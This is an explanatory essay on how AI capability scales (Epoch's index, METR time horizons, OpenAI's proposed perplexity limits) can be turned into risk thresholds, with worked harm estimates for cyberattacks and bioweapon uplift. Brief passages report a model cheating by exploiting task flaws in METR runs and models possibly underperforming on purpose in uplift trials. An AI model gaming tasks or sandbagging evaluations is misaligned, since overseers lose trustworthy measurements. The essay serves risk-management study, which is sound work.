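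Even this equality depends on a choice of formula. For benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, a statistician could replace each model's capability C with c = e<sup>C/10</sup> and each difficulty D with d = e<sup>D/10</sup>. The odds of success would then be c/d, and every predicted score would stay the same. But models at 130, 140 and 150 would have values in the proportion 1 to 2.7 to 7.4, so the upper gap would be 2.7 times the lower one. Both versions fit the benchmark results equally well, so those results can't establish which version has the true distances. Epoch's version is convenient because equal distances correspond to equal steps in log-odds.

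Equal gains in log-odds can add very different amounts of harm. Suppose criminals attempt some attack 1,000 times a year, each success costs $1 million, and the attack behaves like a benchmark with difficulty 190 and a slope of 0.1. A ten-point improvement in the model from 130 to 140 raises the chance of success from 0.25% to 0.67% and adds about $4 million of expected harm a year. A ten-point improvement from 170 to 180 raises the chance from 12% to 27% and adds about $150 million.

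The index also combines many skills, so two models with the same score may differ greatly at hacking or biology. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a dispute over comparing models from different companies. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which includes private benchmarks, so its numbers differ from Epoch's. The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's numbers to Epoch's scale and concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was just ahead of OpenAI's models, whereas Claude models had usually been well below them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the analysis was meaningful. Mowshowitz thought it probably was, but preferred to compare Claude models with one another because they share the same relative weaknesses on the index.

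### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It has skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and then runs an AI system on the same tasks. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve very like Epoch's, with the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty:

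odds of success = (h / t)<sup>k</sup>

where h is the horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task and k determines how fast success falls off with length. If k is 1, a system with a horizon of 8 hours has even odds on an 8-hour task and odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, on a 2-hour task. Its 80% horizon is then 2 hours.

The natural step on this scale is a doubling, because each doubling of h multiplies the odds of success on a given task by the same factor. An extra hour therefore matters much more at a horizon of one hour, which it doubles, than at a horizon of 100 hours, which it increases by 1%. Hours are easier to picture than ECI points, and a reader who knows the job can judge what a system with a horizon of one working day might do.

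Doublings of the horizon still differ in how much danger they add. With k at 1, a system whose horizon grows from 10 to 20 minutes raises its chance of completing a 20-hour task, such as AISI's 32-step network, from 0.8% to 1.6%. An increase from 10 to 20 hours raises that chance from 33% to 50%. Longer tasks may also require a different kind of work. A ten-minute task mostly requires knowing the answer, while a two-week task requires planning, noticing mistakes and remembering why you chose one approach over another. The doubling from 10 to 20 minutes therefore need not take as much skill as the one from one week to two.

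METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show how uncertain a position on the scale can be. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. Under the formula above, again with k at 1, the model's chance of success on a 20-hour task would be 36%, 78% or 93%.

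The larger values are also extrapolations, because few of METR's tasks take a person anywhere near 71 hours. None of the scoring rules is clearly right for judging danger. Counting a run won by cheating as a success exaggerates the model's skill, since the run doesn't show that the model can do the work, but counting it as a failure may hide an ability to find ways around obstacles, which is much of what an intruder does.

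### Log-perplexity and OpenAI's common limits

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based partly on log-perplexity. This is the average error of a base model (one that has only been pretrained) when it predicts text outside its training data. The error for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a log-perplexity of zero.

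Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. The better a program predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it, because it can use short codes for likely tokens, so prediction and compression are the same skill. He says later phases of training mostly draw out abilities that pretraining has already created. He connects four points on the scale with what models could do. The last column of the table is calculated. It shows the constant probability of the right token that would give the same score, on the usual assumption that the scores use natural logarithms.

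| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| About 0.76 | A model he does not name | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems | 47% |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown | 50% to 51% |

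The distances in the first column don't indicate how much a model's abilities will change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 0.08 apart, and the expected window begins 0.06 below the model that did the mathematics. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. In a post on the proposal, Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but doubts it shows that the lower score caused the jump, because almost everything about the models was improving at the same time.

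Pachocki wants an industry standard with a series of limits, the first of which developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone towards that might be a successor to the present monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He would base the limits on perplexity because benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity since its early models. He adds that the measure works no matter how much of the research AI does itself, and he thinks AI could produce a rapid succession of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

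OpenAI's chief scientist expects new abilities in the window of 0.68 to 0.70, but PYMNTS, a business news site, notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal also leaves open what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it. In a later statement, OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and said that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the models.

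The comparison with IQ is apt, though perhaps not for the reason OpenAI intended. IQ scores are calculated by converting a person's rank in the population to a position on a bell curve with a mean of 100, so ten points don't necessarily represent the same amount of intelligence at 90 as at 140.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his measure. Scores are hard to compare between companies, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Critics have focused on the difficulty of comparing companies and the omission of progress after pretraining.

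### Comparing scores between companies

Companies cut text into tokens in different ways, and the average error per token depends on how many tokens there are. Suppose two models predict a file of 1,000 bytes equally well, with a total error of 190. If one company's tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens, its model has a log-perplexity of 0.76. If the other's cuts it into 300, its model has a log-perplexity of 0.63 and seems to have moved past Pachocki's window. When the total error is converted to bits and divided by the number of bytes instead, both models score 0.27 bits per byte.

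*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) raised this objection on the day the proposal appeared. Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Three OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. Davidmanheim accepted that the proposal left room for an adjustment, but thought a good-faith offer of a common rule shouldn't leave rivals to explain why the rule must change to be fair.

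Companies can compare scores when they cooperate. OpenAI let Microsoft use its evaluation data, and the two companies use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, apparently the model TecnoAndroid calls MAI Base 2. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying this is in the same ballpark as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called the comparison a special case and expected that others would need bits per byte and new evaluation data.

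Distances within OpenAI's series may not be exact either. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published graph doesn't correct for this. The evaluation data are also narrow. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code. Pachocki concedes that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph might be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes OpenAI's admission that the amount of test data was small.

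*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) gives some support for using code. Ivanov measured the base models of 19 openly available reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all from after the models' training data ended. Scores on the three mixes correlated strongly, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. Scores on individual datasets agreed less well, so a common limit would be safer if it were based on a broad mix than on one company's code.

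PYMNTS also reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model can be good at predicting what people write and still reproduce their errors. This is a reason not to use perplexity as a test of reliability, but it matters less when perplexity is used to set a limit on dangerous ability.

### Progress after pretraining

Two models with almost the same log-perplexity can differ greatly in ability, because some of the largest gains of recent years barely changed perplexity. Pachocki says that step-by-step reasoning drastically increased what models can do without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz found little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from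 what happens after pretraining, though pretraining has improved markedly since GPT-5.3.

Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the log-perplexity of its base model, adjusted for tokenizers. He used 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). This is about 52% of the overall gain among the best open models, which was 13.3 points a year.

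If this held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A fixed limit would also allow more capable systems every year. After two years, a model at the same log-perplexity would be about 14 ECI points stronger, roughly what the best open models gain in one year without a cap. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models, especially if companies that could no longer improve pretraining shifted their effort to other methods. If those methods then improved faster, the cap would slow progress by less than he estimates.

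In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) favour a cap on perplexity as a start, but conclude that a durable slowdown would need other limits too. They consider it plausible that further training could already turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter systems despite the cap.

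A company might also raise its model's perplexity on purpose. A model that never produces the letter Z gives probability zero to every token containing it. Its perplexity is then infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite, but it could be highly capable in every other way. Auditors would notice that trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where it's unclear what counts as cheating, such as a model trained to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps, or a company that changes its tokenizer. They would have auditors read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a company could easily raise perplexity while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, but agreed that a limit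 on pretraining alone is fundamentally insufficient.

A cap can also make the distance to the next limit misleading. Researchers would go on finding better training methods that their company couldn't yet use in full. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. The time needed to reach the next limit would shrink while the model's score stayed the same. If the company then lifted or broke the cap, it could catch up very quickly, and a thief could use the methods at once.

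Despite these faults, perplexity reflects the efficiency gains that weaken compute limits. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and who, speaking personally, preferred it to compute alone for this reason. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, even if outsiders could at first only compare models from the same company. He added that securities rules might make this difficult for Anthropic before December 14, because the company had recently gone public.

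### The unknown floor

No model can predict text perfectly. After the words "my phone number is", even the best possible predictor has to guess. Log-perplexity therefore has a floor above zero, and a better model can remove only the error above that floor, which is called the reducible error. Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is. As models approach it, he expects smaller improvements in perplexity to correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

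The size of a step then depends on the floor. With a floor of 0.50, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 0.07 of the 0.26 above the floor, or 27% of the reducible error. With a floor of 0.65, the same improvement removes 0.07 of 0.11, or 64%. The table gives the share of reducible error that each step on OpenAI's scale removes.

| Step | If the floor is 0 | If the floor is 0.50 | If the floor is 0.65 |
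|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| 0.91 to 0.76 | 16% | 37% | 58% |
| 0.76 to 0.69 | 9% | 27% | 64% |

The step into Pachocki's window is smaller than the one before it if the floor is 0.50, but the largest of the three if the floor is 0.65. The order reverses at a floor of about 0.63. Both 0.50 and 0.65 are compatible with the scores OpenAI has published, so a developer can't tell from those scores whether the next 0.07 would be a modest advance or the largest yet.

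The floor also affects how much more compute or efficiency a step takes. Later versions of the scaling law apply to the reducible error, which is the error above the floor, so each tenfold increase in compute or efficiency removes a fixed share of it. For the same exponent, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about 3.2 times as many tenfold increases with a floor of 0.65 as with a floor of 0.50.

Researchers can estimate a floor by training many models of different sizes and extending the curve, but the estimate is sensitive to how the curve is fitted. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated a floor of 1.69 per token for a large mix of text. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch refitted data reconstructed from the same study and got 1.82. Those values don't apply to OpenAI's code, which is more predictable than ordinary text, but the 0.13 difference between them is almost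 as wide as the range from 0.50 to 0.65.

Larsen and colleagues aren't very concerned about the floor. They see it as a problem for deciding when to slow down, and they think inadequate safeguards mean that time has already come. Their answer is reasonable for a first limit at today's level, which needs no distance, but it doesn't help with the successive limits that Pachocki wants. If companies spaced them evenly at 0.76, 0.69 and 0.62, and the floor were 0.50, the first step would remove 27% of the remaining reducible error and the second would remove 37%. If the floor were 0.65, no model could reach the third limit, however dangerous it became.

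## Working back from tolerable harm to a test score

A developer can set a test-score threshold by working back from the harm it is willing to tolerate. The scales in use don't show where the threshold should be, because none of them measures danger itself. Koessler and colleagues describe three steps: set a risk threshold, model how harm could occur, and find the level of capability at which expected harm would exceed the risk threshold. The developer then has to choose a test result that indicates that level of capability.

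Without AI, the 200 gangs that attack hospitals each year cause $100 million of expected harm. Suppose the developer will tolerate another $50 million a year from its system. The system could add harm by attracting more gangs, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or making each success more damaging. If only the success rate changes, the developer can tolerate a rise from 1% to 1.5%, since 200 attempts × 0.015 × $50 million per success is $150 million. The capability threshold is the level of ability that would raise the gangs' success rate to 1.5%. The developer then estimates how results on its 100 practice networks relate to success against hospitals. If it concludes that a system scoring 40 would give gangs a 1.5% success rate, the danger point is 40, and the bar should be set there or, with a safety margin, lower.

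A mistake at any step carries through to the score. If the system also tempted another 100 gangs to try, the 300 attempts would use up the whole allowance even at the old success rate of 1%, and the developer could tolerate no uplift at all. If the developer overlooks a way of causing harm, the estimate leaves it out and the threshold ends up too high. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, say most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Koessler and colleagues think a complete list isn't feasible for a general-purpose technology and would start with a few key scenarios.

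### How other industries chose their limits

Regulators have set tolerable levels of risk in three ways, according to Koessler and colleagues. Some looked at the risks people already accept, for instance by driving. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. A few weighed costs against benefits. Shipping regulators used aviation's revenues and safety record to work out how much benefit society should get for each death it risks, then applied that ratio to ships. This method would be hard to use for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

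Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the yearly probability they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. An AI developer copying an existing limit could therefore justify figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

Some regulators are stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident with 10 × N deaths is a yearly probability of 10<sup>−5</sup>/N<sup>2</sup>. That allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and one with 1,000 deaths once in a billion years. The first limit permits 0.0001 expected deaths a year and the second only 0.000001, a hundredth as many. A developer that adds up expected harm treats a thousand small attacks and one enormous attack as equally bad if the totals match. If the developer fears the enormous attack more, it needs a separate limit for attacks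 of that size.

A limit also means little unless it is clear which harms it covers and over what period. US regulators once limited the risk from each of three dangers in a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the overall level about the same. A developer that set the same limit separately for ten kinds of cyberattack would in effect tolerate ten times as much harm. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of 12 months would fit the business year, but they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then fall outside that period.

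### A calculation for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues have carried out the derivation for cyberattacks, with a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. For each kind of attack j they calculate the expected yearly harm as

E[H<sub>j</sub>] = N<sub>j</sub> × P<sub>j</sub> × h<sub>j</sub>

where N, P and h are the yearly attempts, success probability and harm per success, as in the hospital example. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it.

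Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for total losses without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti produced that estimate from a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, but most victims never report to the FBI. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, then estimate how many more attempts people would make with the model and how often those attempts would succeed. The table shows four of the ten.

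| Kind of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Harm per success | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Fraud by business email | 2 million | $250,000 | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
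| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | $3 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01 billion |

A 10% increase in ransomware attempts would add 5,000 attempts a year. If 60% succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added cost is $12 billion a year. The 60% comes from AISI's 32-step network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 tries. Across all ten kinds of attack, the added cost is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public interface.

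They then multiply this total by a factor for how the company releases the model. Public access counts as 1. Releasing the weights counts as 2, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Filters on a public interface lower the factor to between 0.45 and 0.60, depending on the attacker. If the company admits only customers it has checked, the factor is 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who rarely pass the checks, but 0.09 for state-backed attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers.

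| Release | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with filters | $39.3 billion |
| Checked customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion |

To bring yearly harm from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, which counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Because the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small frauds, Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion only as a rough reference. A model that exceeds it in their calculation hasn't necessarily crossed the legal threshold.

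### How much the cyber calculation can support

Anterola and colleagues repeatedly point out that nearly all the inputs are their own assumptions. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they have no source for the release factors. The limit on exposure would be 7% of public access if the baseline were $100 billion, and 0.7% if it were $1 trillion.

They are most confident that the harm from public access exceeds $1 billion, which holds across the whole range. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of $500 billion, so any model assumed to make criminals try between 2% and 20% more often will exceed that limit. To get the total down to $1 billion with everything else unchanged, the increase in phishing attempts would have to be 0.3% instead of 20%, and the other increases would have to shrink in the same proportion. Nobody could check an increase that small against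 crime statistics whose margin of error is hundreds of billions of dollars.

The total could also be far off in either direction. The researchers count only the extra attempts, which assumes that criminals who were already active gain nothing from the model. If those criminals had the same success rates as the newcomers, the six most common kinds of attack alone would add about $164 billion. Defenders can also use AI, and if that cancelled all the added harm from phishing, email fraud and other high-volume crime, $18.25 billion would remain.

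The success rate for attacks on large companies is just as uncertain. Besides the 60% from AISI's network, Anterola and colleagues estimate 8.4% by multiplying the probabilities of an attack's separate stages. They call this sevenfold difference an open question. At the lower rate, attacks on large companies would add about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

A bigger difficulty for setting a threshold is that the calculation doesn't show which test score is dangerous. A model that never completed the 32-step network would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm, because most of the harm comes from phishing and fraud, which the network doesn't test. On these assumptions, models were about 50 times over the limit before any finished the network once. The authors base their proposed trigger, a completion rate distinguishable from zero, on the change in ability it marks, and say it would stand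 even if the dollar figures changed.

The calculation is more useful for comparing ways of releasing a model. It shows that the decision depends heavily on who can get access, and that an auditor would have to measure how often criminals pass identity checks, how often they get round monitoring and filters, and how easily they could steal the weights.

They chose the 32-step network because a test that stands in for a danger should be hard enough that current models don't get full marks, should have results confirmed by others, and should bear directly on the risk. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, fails the first condition because models solve about 93% of it. The 32-step network best meets the first and third conditions, but nobody outside AISI has replicated its results yet.

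### Replacing single numbers with a Bayesian network

Multiplying single estimates hides how uncertain each one is. Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node, and arrows show which quantities influence which. For every node, the researchers state how probable each of its values is, given the values of the nodes that point to it. When there is new evidence about one node, an algorithm updates all the others.

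Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model can write phishing messages as well as an expert. If it can, the developer puts the chance that yearly harm exceeds the tolerable limit at 50%, and otherwise at 5%. The overall chance of exceeding the limit is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 18.5%. The model now passes a test that expert-level models pass 90% of the time and weaker ones 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is at expert level rises to

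0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%

and the chance of exceeding the limit rises to about 35%. The developer could require stronger safeguards whenever this chance is above, say, 25%.

Such a network can combine test results, crime reports and expert opinion, giving confident experts more weight. It can also represent attacks that depend on one another. Anterola and colleagues add up their ten kinds of attack as if they were independent, although stolen passwords often lead to ransomware. They agree that a fuller model would need to include such links.

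The approach doesn't supply the missing data, however. Jackson and colleagues illustrate it with phishing but don't propose a threshold. They acknowledge that real networks often reduce each step to success or failure, that somebody has to keep revising the structure as attackers change their methods, and that there are no data on intolerable AI harm against which to check the results. People also have to choose a figure like the 25% in the example, because it can't be calculated, and Jackson and colleagues call defining intolerable risk a societal challenge rather than a statistical one.

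### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues tried the same derivation for biological weapons and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number. Researchers studying cybercrime can observe attempts, successes and losses, and use them to correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no observations to check their estimates against.

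They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. AI helps most with planning and other work that mainly requires information. The remaining stages need materials, equipment or practical laboratory skill, and they limit the chance of success, as the hard step does in a network attack. If an attacker gets through all of these practical stages 1% of the time, even perfect planning can't raise the whole attack's chance of success above 1%. A model could therefore get full marks on a knowledge test and add little danger. Anterola and colleagues warn that this protection may not last, because automated laboratories and specialised design software are weakening the practical barriers. An attacker may also have several routes through one stage, which makes that stage less of an obstacle than it looks.

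No existing test covers the whole chain, has been independently confirmed and is still hard enough for current models, so the researchers describe only what a future bar would look like. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage with a range of uncertainty, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulated scenarios. The bar might be an uplift of 2 at the 90th percentile of those scenarios, with the gain concentrated in the practical stages. Even this bar would be meant for mass-casualty attacks that kill far more people than the 50 deaths in California's law.

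### Uplift multiples as bars

Anthropic set numerical thresholds for biological uplift in 2025. In a trial described in its system card for Claude Opus 4, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic had estimated the damage from different biological agents and concluded that an uplift of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, while 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic therefore derived these thresholds from tolerable harm, but the card doesn't include the calculation.

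The group with only the internet scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. That was below the lower bar, but close enough that Anthropic felt it couldn't rule out the danger, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

Later trials scored written laboratory protocols and set the threshold at an uplift of 2. Anterola and colleagues report an uplift of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The groups were small and the published figures have no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Models may also have recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse.

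A multiple is an attractive bar because, if only the success rate changes, multiplying it by 2.8 multiplies expected harm by 2.8. But a score for a written plan isn't a success rate. If an attack had four steps and the score were the probability of completing each one, raising the score from 25% to 63% would make the whole attack about 40 times as likely to succeed. If the attack depended on laboratory skill that the model couldn't provide, the same increase might barely change its chance of success.

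The control group's score also limits how high the multiple can go. If people without the model score 25%, a perfect score with it is only a 4x uplift, so no model could reach a threshold of 5x. If the control group scored 10%, a model that brought people to 50% would reach that threshold. Setting the threshold on the assisted group's score, or on the difference between the two groups' scores, would avoid this problem.

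Companies have used multiples in cybersecurity too. According to Jackson and colleagues, the AI company Magic set a threshold at a tenfold reduction in what it costs an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break into critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework counted a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing important hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped this criterion, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

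The same proportional increase in risk can mean very different amounts of harm for different dangers. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They favor expressing added risk in absolute terms, such as deaths or dollars a year. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, doubling successful phishing would cost tens of billions of dollars, whereas doubling the chance of an attack that almost never succeeds might add very little expected harm.

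### Cut scores set by experts

Exam boards have to choose pass marks without a formula for the harm a bad nurse or pilot would do. They ask experts where to set the mark, and have developed several methods for doing this consistently. These methods could also help set thresholds for AI systems when nobody can model the harm.

In the Angoff method, which the American psychologist William Angoff described in 1971, each expert imagines a candidate who is just good enough to pass. The expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly, then adds up the probabilities to get the candidate's expected score. The average of the experts' expected scores becomes the pass mark.

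For AI, the experts would imagine a borderline-dangerous system, one just capable enough to cause the most harm they would tolerate. Suppose the developer's 100 practice networks fall into four groups, and three security experts estimate how often such a system would break into a network in each group.

| Networks | Number | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly defended | 40 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
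| Ordinary | 30 | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Well defended | 20 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Very well defended | 10 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected score | 100 | 58.5 | 46 | 38 |

The first expert's score is 40 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.05, or 58.5. The three experts' scores average 47.5, with a standard error of about 6, so another panel might easily arrive at 42 or 53. Exam boards usually let the experts discuss their estimates and see how real candidates did, then estimate again. This tends to bring the estimates closer together, though they can still be wrong.

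In the bookmark method, experts receive the questions in order of difficulty. Each expert places a bookmark where the borderline candidate's chance of success falls below a set level, often two-thirds, and the board converts that position into a score. Each expert therefore makes one judgement instead of one per question. For AI, the order would have to come from the results of earlier systems, because a task that is easy for a person can be hard for an AI system.

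In the contrasting-groups method, experts who know real candidates, but not their scores, sort them into competent and not competent, and the board picks the score that best separates the two groups. An AI developer would have to sort existing systems into tolerable and intolerable ones using evidence of what people had done with them. If safeguards work, the intolerable group will be almost empty, so the developer will have little data for setting the threshold.

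Security experts haven't worked with a series of borderline-dangerous AI systems the way a teacher has worked with hundreds of pupils who only just passed. They may picture a human hacker with evenly developed skills, but a real system could be excellent at one task and fail at an easier one. The experts also have to agree beforehand on how much harm counts as borderline. Otherwise, the gap between 38 and 58.5 may reflect disagreement about tolerable harm rather than about the system.

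The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't provide for panels of this kind. The closest method in AI research is expert elicitation. Anterola and colleagues draw on a study by Barrett and colleagues in which experts estimated, over several rounds, how much AI would help with a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Researchers then put the estimates into a harm model. An Angoff panel would work in the other direction, starting from a given level of danger and estimating what a system that dangerous would score. A developer could set a bar with each method and compare the two. A wide gap would be a reason not to trust either bar very much.

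### Harm compared with what

In the hospital example, the developer counted only the harm that its system would add. This added harm is called marginal risk, and its size depends on what the developer compares its system with. Suppose a company tolerates $1 billion of added harm a year and compares each new model with the best one already available. If every model adds $0.9 billion, all of them pass. After five releases, yearly harm is $4.5 billion higher than before the first, although nobody decided to tolerate that much.

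Jackson and colleagues criticise frameworks that compare new models with earlier AI, because this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Amazon's cyber threshold, for example, refers to help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", so it rises whenever somebody publishes a more capable tool. The problem gets worse with several companies. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each also takes account of the systems it expects from its rivals, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

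There is still a good case for marginal risk, which Koessler and colleagues usually prefer where AI worsens an existing danger. Cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, so a limit of $1 billion on total harm would rule out every model, including one that helped no criminals. A company can also change only the harm its own decision adds. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, holding back a new one hardly hinders them but keeps it from honest users, including people who defend networks.

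A fixed baseline stops the drift. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares it with a world without generative AI. In the example, the second model would count as adding $1.8 billion and would fail. But over time, testers will find it harder to recruit a control group that works as people did in 2021. Even Anterola and colleagues' baseline "without AI" comes from an estimate of cybercrime in 2026, which presumably includes some crimes committed with AI. A fixed baseline can also make a company hold back a model that adds nothing to what its rivals already offer.

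A developer can use both comparisons. The fixed baseline shows how much danger AI has added in total, and the moving baseline shows how much a particular release would add. If the total is too high but the next release adds little, stopping that release won't solve the problem. The safeguards on all comparable models need to improve, which no single company can bring about.

### Who may choose the tolerable harm

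Companies choose how much harm to tolerate whenever they release a model, even if they never state a figure. The figures they do state can differ from those in law. xAI's framework defines a catastrophic event as one with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas California's law starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally make this choice, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, while the company gets the revenue. Jackson and colleagues add that people don't choose to expose themselves to AI-enabled cyberattacks, and that public opinion can take a long time to force a change in safety standards.

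A regulator would still depend on the companies for much of the calculation. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about attackers and weaknesses in national defences. Because companies have an incentive to underestimate the harm, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could make them bring in outside assessors and give each assessor only one stage of an attack to estimate. An assessor who sees only one of the numbers being multiplied would find it harder to steer the result to just under the limit.

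## The safety margin between the bar and the danger point

A developer that puts the danger point at 40 practice networks should set its bar below 40, because a system can be more capable than its score suggests and can become more capable after the test. The safety margin has to allow for both.

### What the margin has to cover

Testers may not bring out everything a system can do. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had missed much was low. Attackers can experiment for as long as they like, whereas Anthropic aims, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month.

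Scores also vary by chance. A system that can break into 40% of all networks of a certain kind will usually break into 30 to 50 networks in a test set of 100. The developer also keeps training the system between tests, so a system that was well below the danger point in January may no longer be in April, when the next test is due.

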